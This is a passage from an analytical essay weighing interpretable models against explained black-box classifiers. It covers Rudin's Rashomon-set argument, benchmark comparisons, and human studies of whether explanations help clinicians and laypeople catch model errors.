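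The group differences were fairly easy to reduce. The researchers modified two of the methods, both based on CORELS, to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than five percentage points in the training data. The differences also shrank on held-out data, accuracy changed little, and the rule lists became slightly longer at most. The constraint did not make individual assignments less arbitrary. A court using such a model could give Black and White defendants readable decisions at the same rate and still be unable to tell a defendant why he was sent to the black box, except that no rule covered him.

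## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Developers who send the hard cases to a black box expect it to predict them better than readable rules would. Many people in machine learning assume more generally that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of earlier arrests, where each column has a plain meaning. On such data, she writes, complex classifiers often do not perform significantly differently from much simpler ones when the features are well prepared. She accepts that some field might need a black box, but says she has not found such a field in her work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

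This claim is easy to defend, because one good counterexample refutes a necessary trade-off. The additive model for pneumonia, which had a higher AUC than random forests on the same patients, is enough. (The tie between rule lists and COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, since Rudin thinks COMPAS is itself a fairly simple model that its owner keeps secret.)

Saying that interpretable models are always as accurate would be a much stronger claim. Rudin and Carlson (2019) come close to it in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, telling readers they can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable. A hospital needs to know how often an interpretable model would be less accurate on tasks like its own, and by how much.

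Rudin also criticizes the evidence for the trade-off. DARPA, the American military research agency, published a graph in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no numbers and it isn't based on data. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have reason to pick datasets on which their new method performs best and to tune the competing methods carelessly. That would exaggerate the differences between methods. The same incentive presumably affects researchers who promote interpretable models.

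### Manholes and credit scores

Rudin came to interpretability through a project with Con Edison, New York City's power company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. About 1% of Manhattan's manholes do so each year, she says in a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*. The data included accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, free-text repair tickets and reports from a new inspection programme.

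On a single, unchanged version of this data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped more than switching algorithms. When the engineers saw that one model used the number of neutral cables, they objected that this number should not matter, and the team found a flaw in the database. According to Rudin, fixing such problems improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse ones, which use few features.

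The project is good evidence that reading a model can help people improve the data. It is weaker evidence about how accurate different kinds of model are, because a black box could also have been trained on the corrected records, and Rudin does not report how well one would have done. She also doesn't say what "performance" means in the 1% figure. If it means accuracy, 1% could be a lot, because a program that predicted no fires would be about 99% accurate.

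Rudin's other main example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes on this data. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of her recent talk, adds that her group matched the black boxes with scoring systems that fit on a single slide.

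*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still describes a trade-off. It explains that models made of many decision trees became popular because they predict better than logistic regression, but lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, which is harder with these models. This is compatible with the tie on FICO's data, because logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models, and an additive model with curves may recover most of the accuracy that logistic regression loses. But FICO's data is only one dataset, and other lenders' data may not give the same tie.

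### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect many such ties. In data analysis, many different models often describe the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

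$$\hat{R}(F,\theta) = \left\{ f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \right\}$$

For a classifier, L̂(f) can be the share of training cases that f gets wrong. The model f̂ makes the fewest mistakes, and θ is the extra error we tolerate. With θ = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of f̂'s. This set is similar to F* from the discussion of underspecification, but it is defined by error on the training data rather than on the whole distribution.

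Here is a small invented example. A lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features.

| Borrowers with | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither late payments nor high debt | 400 | 40 |
| High debt only | 200 | 94 |
| Late payments only | 200 | 96 |
| Both | 200 | 150 |

A rule predicts "default" or "repay" for each of the four groups, so there are 16 possible rules. The best four are below, and the others all make at least 380 mistakes.

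| Predict default for borrowers with | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both late payments and high debt | 280 | 28.0% |
| Late payments | 288 | 28.8% |
| High debt | 292 | 29.2% |
| Either | 300 | 30.0% |

With θ = 0.02, the Rashomon set contains these four rules. The Rashomon ratio, which is the set's share of the class, is one quarter. The best rule uses both features, but a lender willing to accept 0.8 percentage points more error could use late payments alone.

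Rudin's argument generalizes from cases like this:

1. Data are limited, so many models in a large class can be nearly as accurate as the best one.
2. If these models are numerous and differ in their predictions, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them closely.
3. Those simpler functions would then be nearly as accurate too.
4. So a model that is both accurate and interpretable often exists.

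The evidence for the opening premise is indirect. Random forests, neural networks and other methods often score about the same on the same dataset, although their models have very different forms. The step to simpler functions is the weakest part of the argument. Rudin says only that a large enough set "probably" contains functions that simpler ones can approximate.

One can easily invent data for which that step fails. Suppose 1,000 patients are divided equally into four groups, which take only drug A, only drug B, both or neither. Of the patients who take exactly one drug, 90% recover, compared with 10% of the others. A rule that predicts recovery only for patients who take exactly one drug is wrong for 10% of patients. The next best rules are wrong for 30%, so with θ = 0.02 the Rashomon set contains only the first rule. Any rule based on only one of the drugs is wrong for half the patients.

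### What the theorems assume

Semenova, Rudin and Parr compare a complex class F₂ with a simpler class F₁ inside it. For example, F₂ could be all linear models and F₁ the scoring systems among them. Suppose that some model in F₁ has a true error within γ of the best in F₂, which they write f₂*. For errors between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ε the best training error in F₁ satisfies

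$$\hat{L}(\hat{f}_1) \le L(f_2^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 training cases and ε = 0.01, the last term is 1.5 percentage points. If the best complex model is wrong 20% of the time and γ is one point, a full search of the simple class would find a model with a training error of at most 22.5%. Its true error should not be much higher, because a small class of models has limited ability to memorize the training data. If the class contains a million models, a standard bound that Rudin and Carlson explain limits the true error to at most about 3 points above the training error, with 99% probability.

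The theorem assumes that the simple class contains a good model, which is the point in dispute. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on errors over the whole distribution. Semenova and colleagues therefore ask how large the set of good models must be to make it likely. If the simple class were a random sample from 100,000 complex models, of which 1% were good, 526 simple models would be enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156.

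They admit that random sampling is artificial. Interpretable models share a restricted form, so they can all fail together, as the one-drug rules do. It is more realistic to assume that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that the loss changes smoothly between them. Under that assumption, a large Rashomon set implies that an accurate simple model exists. Additive models may nearly satisfy the assumption on many tabular datasets, but a short list of rules about pixels surely would not.

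In the same paper's experiments on 52 public datasets, the researchers increased the depth of decision trees or the degree of polynomials and measured the error and the Rashomon ratio. On every dataset, the error fell at first and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller and smaller share of the class. This suggests that within a family of models, extra complexity soon stops reducing error. A deep tree can still be less accurate than a random forest, so these results do not show that trees are as accurate as every black box.

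### Noisy labels

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest that the sets are often large because many outcomes are partly random. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years may depend on whether they find a job, which can't be known from any record made today.

A short calculation makes the idea plausible. Suppose each label flips with probability ρ, regardless of the model. A model with error e on the original labels then has an error of

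$$e' = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e$$

Suppose a complex model has 5% error and a simple one has 8%. If 20% of the labels flip at random, their errors become 23% and 24.8%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. With θ = 0.02, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues add a second mechanism, which depends on how analysts choose models. Noise makes training error less reliable, so complex models do worse on new data than in training. Analysts see this in validation and switch to a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are good. When Semenova and colleagues added noise in experiments, the tree depth that did best in validation fell. They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of small trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon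 sets is mostly experimental.

The source of the noise matters more than Semenova and colleagues' argument suggests. If the outcome itself is random, the complex model's advantage really is smaller. If clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, the complex model's error rate on what actually happened is still 3 points lower, but the wrong labels hide this. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, and they expect clerical errors to cause some of that noise. Two models that predict recorded arrests equally well may therefore differ in how accurately they predict crimes.

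### What the argument leaves open

An accurate simple model is not necessarily one that people can read. In the theorems about finite classes, "simpler" only means that the class contains fewer models, so a class of a thousand neural networks would count as simple even though nobody could read any of them.

The argument also doesn't show how to find the model, which Rudin concedes may be hard. The search for the best scoring system for spam emails, for example, stopped with a gap of 27.8%. According to INFORMS, Rudin thinks researchers long underestimated interpretable models because the algorithms for building them searched badly. This is plausible for decision trees, since the standard methods never change a question once it is in the tree.

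Having many good models also has a cost for the people they classify. In the loan example, the four rules agree about 600 borrowers and disagree about the other 400. Someone with high debt and no late payments would be refused under two of the rules and accepted under the other two. Semenova and colleagues measure such disagreement with "pattern diversity". If aᵢ is the share of distinct sets of predictions in the Rashomon set that are correct for person i, it equals

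$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(1-a_i)$$

For the 400 disputed borrowers aᵢ is ½, and the other 600 add nothing, so the total is 0.2. Two rules drawn at random from the set, possibly the same rule twice, therefore disagree about 20% of borrowers on average. In the experiments, pattern diversity tended to rise with noise on most datasets. So the noise that makes simple models competitive also makes more decisions depend on which model the developers happened to choose.

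Rudin regards the choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. She now proposes that software return all the good models so users can filter them by fairness or other requirements. That would help a careful lender, but it would also let a careless one pick the rule that refused the people it did not want. If the lender has to publish its rule, applicants can at least see which one it chose and argue for another.

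### The case for complex models

Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and that statisticians had kept using simple models that described their data badly. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Breiman thought machine learning had two aims, to predict outcomes and to learn how features relate to them. He thought an accurate black box could serve both, since people learn little from reading a model that fits the data poorly. When he had many good models, he combined them, as his random forests do.

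Part of this case is out of date, because Breiman compared forests with the single trees and linear models of his time, and later additive models are considerably more accurate than those. The general point still holds where conditions favour complex models. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes these conditions as a complex underlying relationship and data that are varied and plentiful enough to learn it.

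Images, speech and text often meet these conditions. Rudin and Carlson agree that deep learning performs best in computer vision, and Rudin notes that the choice of algorithm matters when the inputs are pixels or sound recordings. But she argues that neural networks can themselves be interpretable, and reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. Her group also studied a black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. They found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around those differences. INFORMS says the simpler model performed "nearly as well", which suggests a small loss in performance.

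These results weaken the case for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in image classification, but they rely on a looser definition of interpretability. A judge can work through a rule list by hand, but nobody can do that with a prototype network, because its comparisons depend on layers that are as hard to read as any others. The more broadly Rudin defines interpretability, the easier it is to find an "interpretable" model that matches a black box's accuracy, and the less that match helps a doctor who wants to check the model's reasoning.

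Tabular foundation models now challenge Rudin's argument on structured data too. These large neural networks are trained in advance on many datasets, often artificial ones, and then make predictions for a new table without the usual training. In *Nature*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that one of them, TabPFN, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If such results hold up on medical and legal records, interpretable models may be less accurate than these new black boxes, even though Rudin found that they matched older ones. The new models could also help to build interpretable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which combinations of features an additive model should include.

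### Large comparisons

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by David Hand, which found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Whether that is close enough depends on the task. Suppose predictive power means the improvement over always guessing the most common category. If guessing is wrong 40% of the time and the complex model 10%, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong 13% of the time, which is 30% more mistakes than the complex model makes.

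*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off on such data. This supports Rudin's claim as she states it, but it is compatible with black boxes being more accurate on some datasets, or slightly more accurate on average.

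Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a larger study of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification tasks, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A hospital would therefore have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. The study compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose, if any, by giving up a black box.

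Selbæk and Hammer measured how much accuracy interpretable models lose. Their classification results come from eight datasets. The last column converts each AUC into the number of positive-negative pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

| Model | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model | 0.900 | 100 |
| Predictor built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 | 105 |
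| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

The additive model closes half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes, but it still misranks about a fifth more pairs than the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features.

The comparison is a little unfair to black boxes because the table gives the average of four, while a company would deploy its best one. It is also a little unfair to the additive model, which had no terms for pairs of features. Such terms can capture some interactions, and they slightly raised the AUC of the pneumonia model. Three of the eight datasets are medical, and the others include wine tasting and spam. I would not treat 0.017 as the general loss from using an interpretable model, but a small average loss on tabular data seems more likely than none.

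### What a small lead is worth

Held-out scores measure a lead like this, but they may not reflect real-world performance. Sometimes the lead is only due to chance. Suppose one model is a point more accurate than another on 1,000 patients, and exactly one of the two is right for 6% of those patients. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.8 points, so the model with the higher score could easily be the worse one.

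A real lead in accuracy can also come from a shortcut. In the earlier scanner example, the rule that used the marker was ten points more accurate at the training hospital but 35 points less accurate at the new one. A flexible model has more ways to find such shortcuts. When doctors corrected the pneumonia model's predictions for very old patients, they had good reason to prefer the corrected version even though its accuracy fell slightly.

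But Miller and colleagues found that models with higher held-out accuracy usually also do better on new data, so a hospital that ignored every small lead in held-out accuracy would often choose the worse model. The ties Rudin reports between interpretable models and black boxes were also measured on held-out data or something close to it. If models with equal scores can behave differently, a readable model that matches a black box in testing may still do worse in use. The readable model has an advantage only if someone reads it and acts on what they find.

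A rough calculation shows how large that advantage must be. Let d be the black box's lead in accuracy, and assume that it carries over to deployment. Let h be the accuracy that a hidden fault would cost, and q the probability that such a fault exists, that tests miss it, and that people find and fix it only because they can read the model. The interpretable model is then more accurate on average if

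$$q \times h > d$$

If the lead is one point and the fault would lower accuracy by 15 points, q has to exceed about 7%. If the lead is ten points, as it might be for some images, q has to exceed 67%. The value of q depends largely on how often people notice faults in models they can read.

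## Whether people find more errors with interpretable or explained models

Researchers can study how people use a model at three levels, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as follows:

1. Application-grounded evaluation: experts do their real work, or part of it, with the model. For example, doctors diagnose patients and researchers count the errors they catch.
2. Human-grounded evaluation: people, often without special training, do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation.
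3. Functionally grounded evaluation: nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

The claim that interpretability makes a deployed model safer is about what particular people do with real cases in the time they have, so only the first level tests it directly. A doctor can follow a shallow tree and still miss its mistake. A layperson who can predict a model's output may not know enough medicine to tell when the output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim still see a use for the cheaper levels, but they think formal stand-ins are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated that kind of model.

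Most research on explanations includes no experiments with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. The search terms may have missed some of these studies, but even three times as many would be only about 2% of the papers.

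### Finding a shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, their method for explaining single predictions, on 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. The students saw ten of its predictions, including two mistakes: a husky in snow and a wolf without any. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

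| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations. It also had no good classifier for comparison, so the explanations may have helped students recognize a bad model or just made them more suspicious of any model.

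Another of their experiments avoids the second problem. Their classifier for messages about Christianity and atheism had 94% accuracy on held-out messages but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. After the researchers removed many of the words that would not generalize, a second version had 88.6% accuracy on held-out messages and 69.0% on the websites. Online workers compared explanations from both classifiers, and most picked the second, which had lower held-out accuracy but did better on the websites.

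Workers with no training in machine learning could also improve the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total. The results are strong, but the shortcut consisted of words that anyone could recognize as irrelevant.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave people a harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted. The researchers warned one of the two groups of participants about possible shortcuts.

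The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is a saliency map averaged over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
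|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people without a warning did not clearly reject the shortcut model with any of the methods, and that people with a warning clearly rejected it only with TCAV. Explanations seem to have had some effect even without a warning, since the shortcut model's median rating fell from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and would probably not stop a company from releasing the model. The sound model also got a 3 with influence functions, so that method may only have made people less confident in general.

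The same researchers examined the explanations to look for reasons. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of young children, so a network learned to associate the tag with age. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but a developer who checked only untagged images would not have seen it highlighted. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not use it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the saliency methods revealed it reliably.

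*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But its measure doesn't involve people, and a developer might not notice a shortcut even when an explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

### Reading a model and correcting its mistakes

Those experiments tested explanations of black boxes, whereas *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that people could read directly. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions' predictions matched for nearly every apartment, so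 differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-feature black box had in theirs, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, which would have made their estimates more accurate.

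To test whether people could catch a model's mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model did worse than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worst.

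The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If someone's first estimate is u₁, the model's prediction is m and the final estimate is u₂, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so they gave it a weight of 0.25. This weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. But participants who saw the model's coefficients corrected the unusual prices better than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had estimated every price before they saw the model.

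Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

This is good evidence that being able to read a model does not by itself help laypeople catch its mistakes on individual cases. The experiments did not test whether an estate agent who studied the weights in advance would object to a fixed $350,000 per bathroom. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule did something closer to that.

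### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that was closer to real work. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations.

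Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were heat maps. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

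With the biased model, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without any model.

To spot the bias, a clinician had to notice the bones, realize that they indicated age, and conclude that the model was using age badly. A scoring system that listed "aged 80 or over: 3 points" would have made the first two steps unnecessary. The trial did not test such a model, so its result counts against heat maps more than against Rudin's proposal.

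Overreliance means accepting wrong advice that one could have corrected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced overreliance but did not prevent it. Real products may be wrong much less often, so the experiment does not show how many errors overreliance causes in hospitals.

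Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found overreliance or related biases in 10 of the 57 studies it reviewed. It also found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error.

### Better accuracy without better error detection

Explanations can raise accuracy without helping people find errors. Suppose a decision has two possible answers and an AI is right in a share p of cases. If people follow its correct advice at a rate x and override its wrong advice at a rate y, their accuracy is

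$$p\,x+(1-p)\,y$$

When p is high, accuracy depends mostly on x, so anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will help on average.

In a preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of the cases. Written explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but hardly changed how often they overrode wrong advice, which went from 40.0% to 37.7%.

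Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Seeing these made people follow correct advice more often but override wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. People treated agreement between the two verdicts as a reason to accept the AI's advice, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more reliable when the verdicts agreed.

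People who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for people who saw the separate verdicts and the explanations. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. The next table gives the formula's estimates of what would happen if the AI were less accurate but people still followed and overrode it at the same rates.

| AI's accuracy | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
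|---|---|---|
| 75% (measured) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 52.2% |

The benefit shrinks as the AI's accuracy falls, and below about 47% it becomes a loss. The lower rows are only illustrations, because people might notice that the AI was doing badly and follow it less. But a model with high held-out accuracy can still be wrong more often than right for a small group of patients, and explanations that mainly persuade people to follow it would then do harm.

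Experiments in which the AI is always right can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

### Understanding, trust and decisions

When studies report that explanations "work", they may mean that people understood a model, trusted it or made better decisions with it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies involving clinicians and counts these outcomes separately. It also counts studies of safety, meaning whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

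| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) |

More trust in a model is a benefit only if the model is reliable. In one of the safety studies, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both studies with positive safety results used explanations designed to make people question the AI, for example by presenting opposing arguments. Clinicians' reports of how well they understand a model's outputs are also unreliable. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated their understanding.

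The counts probably make explanations look more helpful than they are, because they give a study of five clinicians the same weight as a study of fifty. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In another, the only real-time deployment among the eight, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heat maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

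*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The improvement was in average accuracy, so it could have come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI in a meta-analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The second figure comes from the few experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

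Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about the kind of classifier a hospital would use to predict sepsis.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers covered 74 studies of mostly older systems and found no clear benefit from explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed those studies and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3),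 but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations go with errors, but none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. In practice, feedback is often late or missing. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

### Hours of inspection and seconds at the bedside

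A developer may spend hours looking for faults in a model as a whole, but a clinician at the bedside has to decide quickly whether one prediction is wrong.

Even with fairly informative explanations, it is hard for a clinician to tell which predictions are wrong. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and its explanation looks odd for 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones. The clinician would see 125 odd explanations, 30 for wrong predictions and 95 for right ones. Overriding the model whenever its explanation looked odd would usually mean overriding a correct prediction, so a busy clinician could reasonably learn to ignore odd explanations.

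A developer could collect all 125, look for something they share, such as a scanner, and test whether it affects the predictions. A false alarm would take some of the developer's time but would not change anyone's treatment, while one real discovery could prevent errors for every later patient.

The trials with clinicians are therefore weak evidence about developers. The experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Adebayo and colleagues are closer to a developer's task, but their participants spent minutes rather than days on it, and few were professionals. None of the experiments above compared how many faults one team found using a readable model with how many another team found using an explained black box.

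Most of the evidence about long inspections comes from case histories, such as those of the pneumonia model and the manhole project. These show that experts can find serious faults by reading a model, but not how often they succeed, because faults that nobody notices are rarely reported. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, for example, found the asthma rule but missed two similar patterns.

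## What to require before deployment: trials, interpretable models or explanations

Nobody knows how often people find a model's serious faults by reading it, but hospitals, courts and lenders have to decide what to require of a classifier before they use it. They could ask for evidence that the classifier works in practice, whether or not anyone understands it. They could, as Rudin proposes, refuse black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Or they could allow black boxes as long as the people affected can get an explanation.

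### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors use both drugs because patients who take them do better. The philosopher Alex John London thinks hospitals should judge opaque classifiers in the same way. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and describe London as one of the two leading figures in the debate. The argument runs as follows:

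1. Medicine knows little about the causes of many diseases, so explanations of why a treatment works are often missing or wrong.
2. Careful tests of outcomes are therefore often more reliable than the theories behind the treatment.
3. A less accurate diagnostic tool leads to more missed diseases and more unnecessary procedures.
4. So hospitals should not give up accuracy for the sake of an explanation unless patients gain something that makes up for the loss.

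Plausible theories have misled doctors before. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

London would restrict each tool to the tasks it has been tested for. On this view, the pneumonia model was right about patients' risk under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for an untested decision. This is fair, but a trial would have revealed the asthma rule only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died, whereas doctors found it by reading the model, without risk to anyone. Even someone who puts trials first therefore has a reason to read a model before the trial begins.

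Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues took a position close to London's in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, arguing that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors judge whether a model is right about an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation instead, both at the hospital that supplied the data and elsewhere. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

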